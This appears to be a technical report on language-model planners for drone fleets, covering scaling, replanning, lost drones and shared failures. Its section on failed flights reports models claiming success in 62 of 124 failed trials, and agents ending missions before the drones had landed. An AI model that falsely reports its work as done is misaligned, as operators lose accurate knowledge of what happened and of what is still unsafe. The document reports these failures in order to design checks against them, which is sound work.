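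The formula also assumes that the drones can divide the work evenly, which isn't always possible. If the caretaker asks for one picture of the north roof and one of the car park, a third drone has nothing to do. The simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles, which could all change the result on a real site.

### What extra drones add to the planner's work

In *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (2025), Wan, Qian and colleagues analysed 14 systems in which language models control robots or simulated characters. They describe three problems that grow with the number of robots. The model has more text to process, the relevant details become a smaller part of that text, and the number of possible action combinations rises exponentially. If each drone can do any of five things next, two drones have 25 combinations and ten drones have almost 10 million.

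For a planner that only allocates tasks, the extra text for each added drone is a minor problem. A drone's lines in the register and the snapshot might come to 100 tokens, so twenty drones would add about 2,000, less than a tenth of the length of DroneServer's tool descriptions. Text that accumulates during a mission is a bigger concern. Wan and colleagues found that prompts grew as tasks went on, mainly because the systems kept adding old events and conversations. Rebuilding the snapshot at each call avoids this.

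Writing the plan takes much longer than reading the input. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both on a small computer of the kind that robots carry. In a two-robot team, an average call took 2.7 seconds to process about 4,000 tokens of input and 10.7 seconds to write 286 tokens. The computer read about 1,450 tokens per second and wrote about 27.

The caretaker's plan in JSON has three lines, or roughly 90 tokens, for each drone. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured, each extra drone would add about 3.4 seconds of writing, and a plan for twenty drones would take over a minute. A large hosted model may write faster, but its reply time will still depend on the length of the plan. If the executor adds the take-off and landing lines, the planner writes only one line per drone, which cuts the writing time by about two-thirds.

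The number of combinations is the hardest of the three problems for a language model, because it writes one plausible combination instead of searching for the best. As the fleet grows, it therefore becomes more important to leave the matching of drones to tasks to a solver and to have the model answer in a compact form, such as the ready-made group movements in the drone shows of Schuck and colleagues.

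### The same model as shared pilot and as commander

The work a fleet creates for a model also depends on what the model has to decide. Park and colleagues tested this with the DroneCATS benchmark. Ten models each directed four simulated drones, both as a shared pilot choosing every move and as a commander of four sub-agents.

Each episode lasted up to five minutes and belonged to one of three tasks. In the easiest, the drones had to find the car with a given number plate. In the next, they had to find a matching sign at the end of one of four corridors, so the commander had to spread them out. In the hardest, they had to read three numbers, add them up and send a drone down the corridor marked with the sum. Each model flew 30 episodes in each role. These are the results for seven of the ten models:

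| Model | Success as shared pilot | Success as commander | Commander's success on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 86.7% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 60.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.3% | 50.0% | 10% |

With 30 episodes per role, chance could produce a gap of about 25 points between two mid-range success rates, so the small gain for Qwen3.5-9B is weak evidence by itself. But all nine off-the-shelf models did better as commanders, which is very unlikely to be luck. The tenth model, which the team had trained to fly drones, scored 3.3% in both roles.

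As shared pilots, the large models took about seven seconds per call, so the fleet moved only about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 times with a commander and sub-agents. A move covers at most 3 metres, so a drone under a shared pilot could travel only about 120 metres before time ran out. The problem with smaller models was that they often gave all four drones the same point and distance when telling them to fly somewhere. Qwen3.5-27B did this in 75% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 43%.

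The comparison was not quite even. The sub-agents always ran Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so a weak model had capable sub-agents when it acted as commander. The commanders also had a map of the area, and some had more time to reason. The fairest comparison is for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which did all the work in both roles and had no extra reasoning time. It gained 23 points as a commander.

The team also tested three commanders without the map. Averaged over the three tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash still succeeded in 73% of episodes and Claude Opus 5 in 80%, well above their results as shared pilots. Qwen3.5-9B fell to 33%, slightly below its result as a shared pilot, so its small gain as a commander may have come from the map.

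Further tests with Gemini 3.7 Flash show what the commander contributed. Each percentage comes from ten episodes:

| Arrangement | Number plates | Matching signs | Adding numbers | Fleet moves per minute (adding numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander that revises its orders | 100% | 100% | 80% | 29 |
| Commander that gives orders once | 100% | 80% | 0% | Not recorded |
| Sub-agents without a commander | 100% | 60% | 10% | 74 |
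| Shared pilot | 100% | 50% | 0% | 8 |

Without a commander, the fleet moved most often but still failed the hardest task nine times out of ten, because no drone collected the numbers. A single set of orders worked when the commander could divide the job at the start, but not when the right orders depended on what the drones found. The caretaker's planner usually runs once per request. That is enough for "photograph three roofs", but "find the leak, then inspect whatever is below it" needs another planning call after the drones report the leak.

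A weak commander may be worse than none. Without a commander, the sub-agents succeeded in 17 of 30 episodes (57%). They apparently ran the same model as in the main test, and if so, five of the nine off-the-shelf commanders did worse than the sub-agents would have done alone.

These simulations all compared ways of organising a fleet of four drones, so they give no evidence about the fleet size at which a single planner starts to fail.

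### Tests with more and fewer robots

Three studies varied the size of the team. The oldest, *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), compared several ways of planning for simulated warehouse robots. Two of the tasks had 4 to 32 robots and two had 4 to 10. In the central version, one model chose the next action for every robot. In the best hybrid, a central model proposed the actions, a separate model for each robot checked that robot's part of the plan, and the central model revised the plan if any part was rejected.

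The central planner was competitive with this hybrid on the easier tasks when there were few robots, but it fell well behind as the team grew. In a warehouse task where robots could block each other, it did worse than the hybrid at every team size. A version without any central model did worst. Its models repeated each other's suggestions at length, and it used the most calls and text.

This result is now mainly historical because the team used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 models from June 2023. GPT-4 could take in 8,192 tokens at once, about a third of what DroneServer's tool descriptions alone require, and the team limited each prompt to 3,500. The central planner also had to avoid collisions by itself. The extra models in the hybrid caught some of its collision mistakes, but a plan check can find crossing routes without a language model for each robot.

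Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, mostly with GPT-4. As the number of agents rose, the success rate dropped sharply in MindAgent, which has one central planner. In CoELA and COMBO, which have no central planner, success first improved and then declined. These two systems also slowed down much more, because their agents held more and more conversations. Model calls grew in proportion to the number of agents in MindAgent, but in proportion to the square of that number in CoELA and COMBO. At those rates, going from 3 robots to 12 would multiply the calls by 4 with a central planner and by 16 without one.

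The third study provides less clear evidence. In Yu and colleagues' system, DynaHMRC, each robot has its own model. The robots describe their abilities, propose ways to divide the work and elect a leader. Each then chooses its own actions, and from time to time they discuss progress and the leader updates the plan. Yu and colleagues compared DynaHMRC with COHERENT, in which one model chooses the next action for every robot at each step. Both systems used GPT-4o to run simulated household robots, which packed objects, sorted blocks and made sandwiches. The robots in each team were all of different types.

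| Success rate | 2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| COHERENT, goal stays the same | 64.8% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| DynaHMRC, goal stays the same | 79.6% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| COHERENT, goal changes during the task | 61.1% | 35.8% | 55.6% |
| DynaHMRC, goal changes during the task | 86.5% | 74.4% | 89.5% |

Yu and colleagues write that COHERENT performs worse as the number of robots grows. The table shows a drop from two robots to three but no further drop with four. The fourth robot also brought new abilities, which may have made some jobs easier. DynaHMRC did better at every team size, so the table is stronger evidence for its approach than for any particular limit on central planning.

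That advantage required more model calls. When the goal stayed the same, DynaHMRC made about 67 calls per task, compared with 18 for COHERENT, and used about 1.8 times as much text in total, though each call was shorter and several could run at once. The robots also still needed some central direction. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on 30,390 examples from such tasks, DynaHMRC succeeded 85% of the time with its elected leader and 72% without one.

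One of COHERENT's failures had little to do with team size. The robots had to collect a book, a fork and some soap. The central model wrongly counted a tube of toothpaste as progress, treated the job as nearly finished and told the robots to wait while the fork was still missing. An ordinary program that compared the collected objects with the request would have found the mistake.

### Whether newer models change the result

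Yu and colleagues also ran DynaHMRC with models other than GPT-4o. GPT-4o succeeded in 82% of tasks whose goal stayed the same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 76%, DeepSeek-V3 in 72%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest Qwen3 model in 37% each. Newer models were therefore not always better at this work. Yu and colleagues ran COHERENT only with GPT-4o, so the results do not show whether a better model would close the gap between the two systems.

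DroneCATS used much newer models but kept the fleet at four drones. On its hardest task, the two best commanders succeeded eight times out of ten, and no other commander succeeded more than four times. The choice of model therefore matters when the planner has to combine several reports. Newer models can probably direct more drones than GPT-4 could, but these studies don't show how many more.

The planners in all three team-size studies also chose robots' actions step by step. The caretaker's planner assigns whole jobs, so it makes far fewer decisions per minute and should be able to handle a larger fleet. It is worth testing at the team sizes where MindAgent or COHERENT failed, but it won't necessarily fail there.

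### When one planner becomes too slow

The number of planning calls gives a rough limit. Suppose each drone needs a new decision every ten minutes and each call takes ten seconds. Three drones then keep the planner busy 5% of the time, and thirty keep it busy 50% of the time. If requests arrive at random and reply times vary, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a call starts:

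```
wait = time per call × busy share / (1 − busy share)
```

The average wait grows quickly once the planner is busy most of the time. It is 10 seconds when the planner is busy 50% of the time, 40 seconds at 80%, and 90 seconds at 90%. If replies also get longer as the fleet grows, long waits start with fewer drones.

A hosted model can handle several calls at once, but two calls that start from the same snapshot can both assign drone C. To avoid such conflicts, the program would have to reserve drones before each call or check every new plan against the latest assignments before accepting it.

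A commander with sub-agents has less time to reply. In DroneCATS, each order lasted six moves, then the drone hovered until the next one arrived. Park and colleagues therefore limited each commander's reasoning to what it could finish in that time. At a medium reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 took 14 to 21 seconds per reply, which was too slow. But a drone on a ten-minute inspection can keep working while it waits for such a reply.

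Reducing the existing planner's work is worth trying before adding another planner. A solver can do the matching, and fixed code can write the routine steps. Wan and colleagues recommend letting one plan cover several actions instead of calling the model before each action. In their tests, smaller local models replied sooner but made tasks take longer overall, because their poorer plans led to more steps.

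### Sub-agents, regional planners and bidding

If these changes aren't enough, the designer can divide the work in three main ways.

Giving each drone its own model, called a sub-agent, lets it react to what its camera shows without waiting for the commander. This helps when a drone has to search for or follow something. It does little for the caretaker's fleet, whose autopilots can already fly to a known roof.

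The main drawback is that every drone now needs a capable model. A model with 2 billion parameters is small enough to run on a computer that a drone can carry, but it may not be good enough. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the commander, Park and colleagues found that untrained sub-agents of this size solved 40% of the number-plate episodes and none of the sign-matching ones. After training on drone data, they solved 90% and 50%, but still none of the episodes that involved adding numbers. Each sub-agent also issues its own flight commands, so the plan check has to inspect those commands as well as the commander's plan.

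A large port could have four zones, each with its own regional planner, five drones and a separate register. Each planner then has less text to process and fewer calls to handle. Wan and colleagues suggest a related arrangement in which nearby agents form groups, each with central planning inside it, and the groups coordinate as equals.

Zones work well when most requests stay within one of them, but less well if the only thermal camera is in the east and most of the hot pipes are in the west. A drone should be on only one register at a time, and moving it to another zone should require both programs to confirm the transfer. Someone also has to decide which planner handles a request that crosses a border. The check for crossing routes should still cover the whole port, because two drones from different zones can meet at the border.

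Under **partial delegation**, a term Mendoza and colleagues use for their simulated rescue team, the planner keeps some decisions and leaves others to the drones. In the caretaker's fleet, the planner could decide that four roofs need inspection before noon and give all four to drones A, B and C. The drones would bid for the roofs based on flight time and remaining battery, as in the auction described earlier, and report the result. The planner wouldn't need to run again each time two drones swapped roofs.

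The drones have to exchange more messages, and bids based on old information can be wrong. The planner also has to leave delegated drones alone until they finish or the planner takes the job back, so the snapshot needs to mark them as delegated. The resulting assignment still has to pass the plan check, because a drone can win the bid for a roof it can't reach safely.

A fixed bidding rule is a better choice for this than a conversation between language models. CoELA's agents prepared a message at every step, but Wan and colleagues found that only 20% of the steps led to any communication. Yu and colleagues also saw robots repeat messages and ask teammates to do things they couldn't do. Conversation may be worthwhile when the robots have to explain something unexpected, but an ordinary program can compare flight times and battery levels.

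### Measuring when to switch

An operator can see most of these problems in the system's logs. The thresholds below are rough starting points, which each operator should adjust to the site:

| What to measure | Sign of a problem | What to try first | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the planner is busy | Over 50% during busy hours | Shorter plans and fewer calls | Regional planners |
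| Time drones spend waiting for orders | Over 5% of flight time | Assign the next job before the current one ends | Partial delegation |
| Plans that fail the plan check at first | The share doubles as the fleet grows | Give the matching to a solver | A stronger model or smaller groups |
| Jobs left out, duplicated or given to the wrong drone | Any increase with fleet size | A check that counts drones per request | Smaller groups |
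| Allocation compared with the solver's best | Over 10% more flight time | Let the solver allocate | None needed |
| Calls caused by what a drone's camera shows | Most of all calls | A fixed tool for the whole search | Sub-agents |

If the planner is slow but its plans are good, splitting the fleet into regions, each with its own planner, will help. If its plans are bad even with only four drones, four copies of it will probably make the same mistakes.

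The operator can also test a larger fleet before buying it, by adding simulated drones to the register and running the same 30 or more past requests with 3, 6, 12 and 24 drones. No aircraft has to fly, because the test needs only the plans, the results of the plan check and the reply times. The simulated drones should differ in position, battery level and equipment, or the choice between them will be too easy. Some requests should arrive together, since a planner that handles them one at a time may fall behind when five people ask at once.

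Such a test does not measure limits outside the planner. When Park and colleagues moved from simulation to real aircraft, they could fly only two drones with a commander instead of four. Each drone ran its own Wi-Fi network, and the networks interfered with each other when more than two drones were in the air.

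## Following the mission and reassigning work

Even a plan that passed every check can go wrong in the air. Wind slows a flight, a camera fails or a battery drains faster than expected. The executor therefore has to keep comparing the flight with the plan, in a loop of four steps:

1. Read each drone's position, height, battery level and flight mode.
2. Compare them with the line of the plan that the drone is carrying out.
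3. Mark the line as done when the flight data confirm it, and release the lines that were waiting for it.
4. If a line has failed or is overdue, try a fixed remedy first and call the planner if that doesn't work.

Only the last step may need the language model. The others are simple comparisons that ordinary code can repeat every second or two.

The executor needs an expected end time for each line to detect when it is overdue. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) describes a simulation in which a drone had to meet a ground vehicle. The simulation included gusts and position errors, and the drone flew 15% slower than the plan assumed, so a leg planned for 100 seconds would take about 118. Any action that ran past its planned end time triggered a new plan. With replanning, the share of flights that cut into their energy reserve fell from 83% to 20%.

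Most delays don't justify a call to a language model. The executor can recalculate the remaining flight times, and if every drone still gets home with its reserve and no routes conflict, the plan doesn't need to change. Borate and colleagues filter events in a similar way. A model on each robot checks whether an event it has detected affects the team's tasks, and only relevant events reach the central planner. When someone threw an unrelated object in front of one robot, the others finished their work without a new plan.

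### Evidence that a job is done

An autopilot usually acknowledges a command before it has carried it out. The executor needs a separate test for completion, which depends on the job:

| Line in the plan | Evidence that it is done | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take off to 30 m | Height within 1 m of 30 m for two seconds | The autopilot accepted the command |
| Photograph the north roof | A stored picture whose time and position match the roof | The drone reached the roof |
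| Lower the radio | No weight on the hook, and the hook is back up | The winch motor ran |
| Return and land | The drone is on its pad with its motors off | The drone is flying home |

In Iannoli and colleagues' Web-of-Drones framework, the model has to read a drone's state to find out whether an action has finished. Some models still stopped too early. With a planning tool and ten simulated drones, Grok 4.1 Fast covered the assigned area in all ten runs, but in three of them it ended the mission before every drone had landed and switched off its motors. For some models, the team wrote helper tools that wait until the drones have arrived or landed.

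Strict tests sometimes reject a job that went well. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a run in which a simulated robot completed its task but could not obtain evidence of this, so the system did not report success. The caretaker's equivalent would be a second flight over a roof that a drone had already photographed. That wastes a few minutes of battery, but it is usually better than finding out the next day that there is no picture.

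### Failed flights reported as successes

A model's own report is poor evidence that a mission succeeded. In Ramos Silva and Burke's trials of DroneServer, the model reported success to the operator in 62 of the 124 flights that failed. In one case, the same message reported that the mission was complete and that the drone was 1,209 metres from the launch point.

The team read all 62 transcripts and traced the claims to three sources:

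| Source of the false claim | Trials | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the server supported it | 34 | A separate test against flight data |
| A true message that sounded like completion | 23 | Clearer wording, such as "accepted, not yet moving" |
| The server wrongly reported completion | 5 | Correcting the server |

The true but misleading message was usually the word "success", which the server returned after accepting a movement command but before the drone had moved. This message also caused the largest group of failed trials, 20 in all, in which the model took "success" to mean that the drone had arrived and sent the next command too soon.

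Better wording would have addressed fewer than half of the false claims. For the 34 that had no basis in the server's messages, the only reliable remedy is to stop treating the model's statements as evidence.

### Waiting and long missions

Timing failed for a related reason. A model can only wait by making more calls, so the length of a hover depends on how many times it checks the drone's status and how long each reply takes. To hover for ten seconds, a model that replies in 0.6 seconds would need about 17 calls, and one that takes 3.1 seconds would need about three. This is why only 26 of Ramos Silva and Burke's 110 hovers came within two seconds of the requested time. The median was 8.3 seconds and the range was 1.1 to 26.7.

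The main results leave out this error because the original test checked only the height and the landing. By that test, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. When the hold is also checked, one model reaches 90% on ArduPilot and three do on PX4. To fix the error, the team proposes a timed wait function on the server and a time stamp in every status reply.

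The same weaknesses do more harm on long missions. In one test, a model had to start a survey of sixteen points, supervise it and land the drone, with more than ten minutes in the air. Three of the nine scored trials passed, up from one before the team raised its limits on the number of calls and the cost.

In a separate test without a language model, a script gave the server a whole flight plan. The drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 items, even though the script was disconnected for four of those minutes. In a run of the shorter benchmark survey, the team shut down the script mid-flight and the drone still reached 27 of 28 items. These runs used different flight plans from the nine supervised ones, so they can't be used to compare scripts and models directly. They show that a mission can continue without the program that started it if the server holds the plan and tracks its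 progress.

Job completion and deadlines should be managed by the code that holds the mission state, which in the caretaker's system is the executor. The planner can read a job's status and explain it to the caretaker, but can't change it.

That code can be wrong too. In 13 failed PX4 trials, DroneServer accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone never flew it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of the 13. The executor should therefore check the drone's movements to confirm every change of status, including the start.

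### One false "done" in a fleet

A false report of success from one drone usually means one missing result, but in a fleet it can also set other drones in motion. In the caretaker's earlier plan, A photographs the north roof from 30 metres and returns, and C then arrives at 50 metres to lower a radio onto the roof. Suppose the executor marks A's return as done when the autopilot accepts the command. If a headwind then delays A over the roof, C will arrive and lower the radio on a cable through A's height.

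A false "done" for the photograph is less dangerous but harder to notice. Drone A flies home, the snapshot lists it as free, and the planner may give it another job. Any later plan will omit the roof, because planners such as Borate and colleagues' reconsider only unfinished tasks.

The risk grows with the length of the plan. If one completion report in twenty is false and the errors are independent, a ten-line plan has a 40% chance of at least one false report.

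Two precautions limit the damage. The executor can check the physical condition again before it releases a drone, so that C is released only if line 3 is marked as done and A is on its pad. It can also store the evidence with each completed line. If the picture turns out to be blank, the program reopens that line and holds back any dependent lines that haven't started.

### How much a checking loop helps

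Zhang and colleagues tested planners that check their own progress in MultiUAV-Plat, a simulator with 1,500 tasks for fleets of 3 to 30 drones. An agent could see only what was near its drones, and hidden tests checked whether each task had succeeded. Their agent, Agent4Drone, plans a few actions, carries them out, observes the drones again and compares the result with the expected one. It then continues, retries or replans. They compared it with ReAct, a simpler agent that also observes the result of each action but has no separate steps for memory, planning and verification.

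Agent4Drone's overall pass rate of 57.9%, against 30.6% for ReAct, was with the model Doubao 2 Pro. The gap was much smaller with a stronger model:

| Tasks passed | Doubao 2 Pro, ReAct | Doubao 2 Pro, Agent4Drone | DeepSeek V4 Pro, ReAct | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Agent4Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching areas | 37.0% | 69.4% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Dividing and patrolling areas | 28.2% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
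| Assigning targets to drones | 26.6% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| All tasks | 30.6% | 57.9% | 63.6% | 70.3% |

Changing the model helped ReAct more than adding Agent4Drone's structure did. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Agent4Drone passed 211 tasks that ReAct failed, but failed 111 that ReAct passed.

In the hidden tests, Agent4Drone with DeepSeek V4 Pro moved its drones the required distance and direction in 98.9% of the relevant cases. The right drone reached the right target in 65.4%, and the drones had the target in the picture in only 51.6%. Many failed tasks were mostly complete but lacked one required pairing of drone and target. Tasks that needed several drones to coordinate had the lowest pass rate, 54.1%, compared with 98.0% for basic operations.

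Agent4Drone did worse than ReAct on some tests of the final state. In one group, it reached the target in 84.5% of tests, compared with 93.4% for ReAct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work should address premature claims of completion, so the agent's own verification step had not eliminated them.

The study did not test the parts of Agent4Drone one at a time, so the gain can't be credited to verification alone. The agents could also query the simulator to find out whether a task had passed, and try again if it hadn't. At a real site, they could do this only if someone had written tests like those in the caretaker's table. For the caretaker's fleet, the evidence supports checking after every job, using ordinary code.

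### A snapshot is old when the answer arrives

The planner works from a snapshot that the program takes before calling the model, and the drones keep moving while the model writes its reply:

```
distance flown = speed × (age of the data + reply time)
               = 6 m/s × (0 s + 3 s) = 18 m
```

Suppose someone asks for a picture of the transformer. Drone A is 50 metres away from it and flying directly away at 6 metres per second, while B hovers 60 metres away. A is nearer in the snapshot, but three seconds later it is 68 metres away and still has to turn round, so B would have been the better choice. The 18 metres A has moved is also more than the 15-metre separation in the caretaker's plan check. If the flight data were already a second old, the error would be 24 metres. If a fleet plan took 50 seconds to write, A's position would be off by 300 metres.

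One remedy is to give the model a predicted state instead of the current one. *VLASH* (2025) does this for robots whose movements come directly from a model. It adds the robot's movements during the delay to its current position, so the model plans from where the robot will be. The caretaker's executor knows A's route and could send the planner A's expected position three seconds ahead. But reply times vary, and the executor can't predict the actions of people or other aircraft in the same way.

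The program therefore has to test the reply against fresh data before accepting it. It should reject any line for a drone that has received another job or dropped out since the snapshot. It should also run the plan check using each drone's expected position when the new plan takes effect.

A drone also needs something safe to do if the answer is late. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, studied this with a simulated ground robot among pedestrians. A small language model read corridor signs that could close the robot's route. When the model answered at once, it made the wrong decision in 25% of missions. Full reasoning reduced this to 1%, but an answer could take most of a minute on the robot's computer.

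Iqbal's robot follows its old plan while the model works on a new one. A program uses the robot's motion and the pedestrians' predicted paths to calculate the last moment at which the robot can brake without coming too close to anyone. If no checked replacement plan is ready by then, the robot brakes. In one comparison, this method cut late arrivals by 64% compared with stopping to wait for each of the model's answers.

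The same calculation works for a drone. Suppose A's route enters a space 60 metres ahead that C may need. At 6 metres per second, with braking at 3 metres per second squared, A needs 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. Allowing another 6 metres for position error leaves 48 metres, which A covers in 8 seconds. A must start braking then unless a new plan has passed the check.

Stopping isn't always safe either. The robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23% of the missions pedestrians, who never gave way in the simulation, walked into it after it had stopped. A hovering drone can also be in another drone's way, so the program should choose waiting points away from the other drones' routes.

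### When a drone stops answering

A silent drone may have crashed, or it may be flying normally with a broken radio link. Several systems start reassigning work soon after the signal stops. In *MATE-BT* (2026), which coordinates teams of different kinds of robots, a robot counts as failed if no signal has arrived from it for 2.5 seconds. When a simulated ground robot failed, another took over its escort task. Reassigning work this quickly is reasonable when a vehicle has stopped on the ground, but a silent drone may still be using airspace.

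If a drone loses the signal from its ground station, its response depends on its preflight settings. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the autopilot waits five seconds by default after the last signal, then can return, land, continue a stored mission or do nothing. At 6 metres per second, the drone covers 30 metres before it reacts. The signal comes from the ground-station program, so a stalled language model won't trigger this response.

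PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a further pause. By default, the drone holds its position for a set time before responding to most failures, so that someone can intervene. If two failures call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, if one failure calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands where it is.

When a drone in the caretaker's fleet loses contact, the best default is to hold briefly and then return, provided each drone has its own return height and pad. Landing at once could bring a drone down on a road or a parked car. Continuing the mission makes sense for a short, checked route stored on board, but the planner's input must include that setting. Otherwise the planner may send A to the car park while B, out of contact, is still on its way there.

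The executor should mark the silent drone as "unknown" instead of "lost". It starts no new lines that depend on that drone and keeps its route home, return height and pad reserved. Urgent work can go to another drone immediately if the new route avoids everywhere the silent drone could be. Routine work can wait until someone sees the drone land or enough time has passed that its battery must have run out.

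An ArduPilot drone stays in its failsafe mode after the ground station reconnects, so a drone that was flying home keeps flying home instead of resuming its task. The executor should treat the task as interrupted and give the drone a new command only after checking its position and battery.

Each drone needs a safe default for low battery that works without a link. PX4 can start a return when the remaining flight time drops to the time needed to get home, so a distant drone turns back earlier than a near one. But the autopilot never triggers this return, and gives no warning, if it has no estimate of the remaining flight time, for example because nobody has entered the battery's capacity. The pre-flight check should include the capacity setting.

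### Who takes over the lost drone's jobs

Suppose B crashes on open ground during the caretaker's mission and its last position confirms this. B was scanning the boiler house for hot spots and still had to photograph the car park. The other two drones are in the air:

| Drone | Minutes of flight left | Remaining job | Minutes to finish and land | Extra minutes for the car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
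| A | 12 | Photograph the fence | 6 | 4 |
| C | 14 | Deliver a first-aid kit | 9 | 5 |

No other drone has a thermal camera, so the program reports the boiler-house scan as impossible for now and gives the caretaker the reason. It counts the scan as unfinished unless the pictures had already reached the ground.

The car park needs only an ordinary camera. With it added to the route, A would need 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 minutes, including the 3-minute reserve, but has only 12 left. C would need 9 + 5 + 3 = 17 minutes and has 14. Neither can add the job, so one drone has to give up another job. C keeps the first-aid kit because that job is the most urgent.

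If the owner ranks the car park above the fence, A can replace the fence with the car park. Dropping the fence saves 3 minutes, so the new route takes 6 − 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, or 10 with the reserve. The fence goes back on the list of waiting jobs, and C's plan doesn't change. If the owner ranks the fence higher, A carries on and the car park waits. *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (2024) uses a similar rule, assigning the tasks with the highest penalties first when there are too few robots.

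Conventional programs make this kind of change quickly. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for fixed-wing drones that passes a damaged drone's remaining tasks to the others. In simulation, one planning calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds, and the routes were about 10% longer than those from a far slower search method. The program assumes that every drone has enough fuel, so a real fleet would also need the battery test.

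Searching an area calls for a different method because several drones can share a lost drone's remaining work. In *LAEI* (2026), a larger controlling drone places new goal points around the lost drone's area, one for each remaining drone, and assigns them to minimize the total distance.

A spare drone on its pad could avoid the need to drop anything, but one spare may not be enough if drones are usually replaced because of low batteries. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) points out that replacement requests can arrive close together. For example, drones that take off at the same time and fly similar routes run low at about the same time. Staggering take-offs spreads out the requests.

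### Replanning for one drone or for all

After a loss, the program has to consider the whole fleet, since any drone might be able to take over a job, but it doesn't have to change every drone's plan. In the example, only drone A needed a new plan.

One reassignment can force another. If only C can take over B's job, A might have to take over C's. *Resilient Temporal Logic Planning in the Presence of Robot Failures* (2023) describes a search that tries the shortest chains of changes first, so if a workable reassignment exists, it finds one with the fewest changes. The 2024 study on robot skill failures tested a local method of this kind in a mission with 250 subtasks and up to 226 failures, where it was faster than reassigning every task.

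*Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (2012) compared plan repair with full replanning in teams of software agents that agree on plans by exchanging messages. Two repair methods needed on average 59% and 43% of the communication that full replanning did, but full replanning tended to produce more efficient plans when a disturbance put the agents in a completely different state. A central planner doesn't need those messages, but leaving a route unchanged still means one less route to check and avoids turning a drone round in mid-flight.

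For the caretaker's fleet, the choice could look like this:

| Event | Who gets a new plan |
|---|---|
| A delay that still leaves enough battery and separation | Nobody; the executor updates the times |
| A failed job that no other drone's work depends on | The drone concerned |
| The loss of one drone | Drones that take over its jobs or depended on them |
| The loss of several drones, or wind that slows the whole fleet | All drones |

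When a language model writes the new plan, the order of the steps needs particular attention. Borate and colleagues ran ten trials in which robots had to recover a dropped object, and the only failure came from a wrong sequence in the new plan. The new plan therefore has to pass the full plan check, with drones already in the air as the starting point. Until it passes, the drones continue only with jobs that the change doesn't affect, or wait at their safe points.

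## Limiting errors that reach the whole fleet

When one drone fails, the others can usually take over its jobs, but an error in the fleet's map may send every drone to the wrong place and leave none to take over. A single fault that affects several drones at once is called a shared failure. A central planner adds to this risk because every drone's orders depend on one model and one interpretation of the request.

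### One planner compared with ten

Suppose a fleet has ten drones and a planner makes a serious mistake in 1% of missions. If all ten drones follow one planner, its mistake misdirects all ten. Alternatively, each drone could have its own planner, with independent mistakes, so an error by one planner doesn't make an error by another more likely.

| | Ten independent planners | One planner |
|---|---|---|
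| At least one drone goes wrong | 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% | 1% |
| All ten go wrong | 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
| Expected number of wrong drones | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |

Over 1,000 missions, both arrangements lead to about 100 wrong flights. With ten planners, these occur in about 96 missions, and in 91 of those only one drone goes wrong. With one planner, they all occur in ten missions.

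If a job needs every drone to be right, such as a survey without gaps, the single planner does better, succeeding in 99% of missions instead of 90.4%. Its worst failures are more dangerous, though, because a person can take control of one stray drone but not ten at once. The 1% is an upper limit on how often the whole fleet goes wrong, because many planning mistakes, such as giving drone B the wrong roof, affect only one drone.

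### Separate planners can make the same mistake

Ten planners that run the same model, read the same request and use the same map do not err independently, and even a small overlap in the causes of their errors matters. If each planner errs 1% of the time, and 1% of those errors have a cause that affects all ten, the chance that all ten err together is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. That is about 10^16 times the chance if their errors were fully independent.

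A simulation in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) gives some idea of how alike such planners can be. Four drones guarded an area against intruders. In one version, each drone had its own copy of the same language model and chose its own task. The program checked the drones once a second, and in 68% of the checks two or more were committed to the same task.

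This measures how often the copies made the same choice, which doesn't show how often they would make the same mistake. The copies also shared a fixed scoring formula that favoured chasing any known intruder, so the model only partly explains the agreement. Still, it would be a mistake to multiply the error rates of ten such planners as if their errors were independent. Models from different developers might have less in common, but they would still receive the same request and map.

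### Where shared failures come from

| Source | Example in the caretaker's fleet | Would a planner for each drone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | "Check the north side" sends all drones to the north fence instead of the north building | A little, if the planners run different models |
| Wrong map or coordinates | Someone swaps east and north in the map file | No, if they share the map |
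| Mistaken belief about progress | The planner counts an unfinished job as done and sends everyone home | Yes, if each planner keeps its own record |
| Model update | A new version interprets familiar wording differently | No, if they all get the update |
| Outage | The model's provider goes offline | Only with separate providers and connections |
| Manipulated input | False information reaches the planner | Only if the other planners don't receive it |

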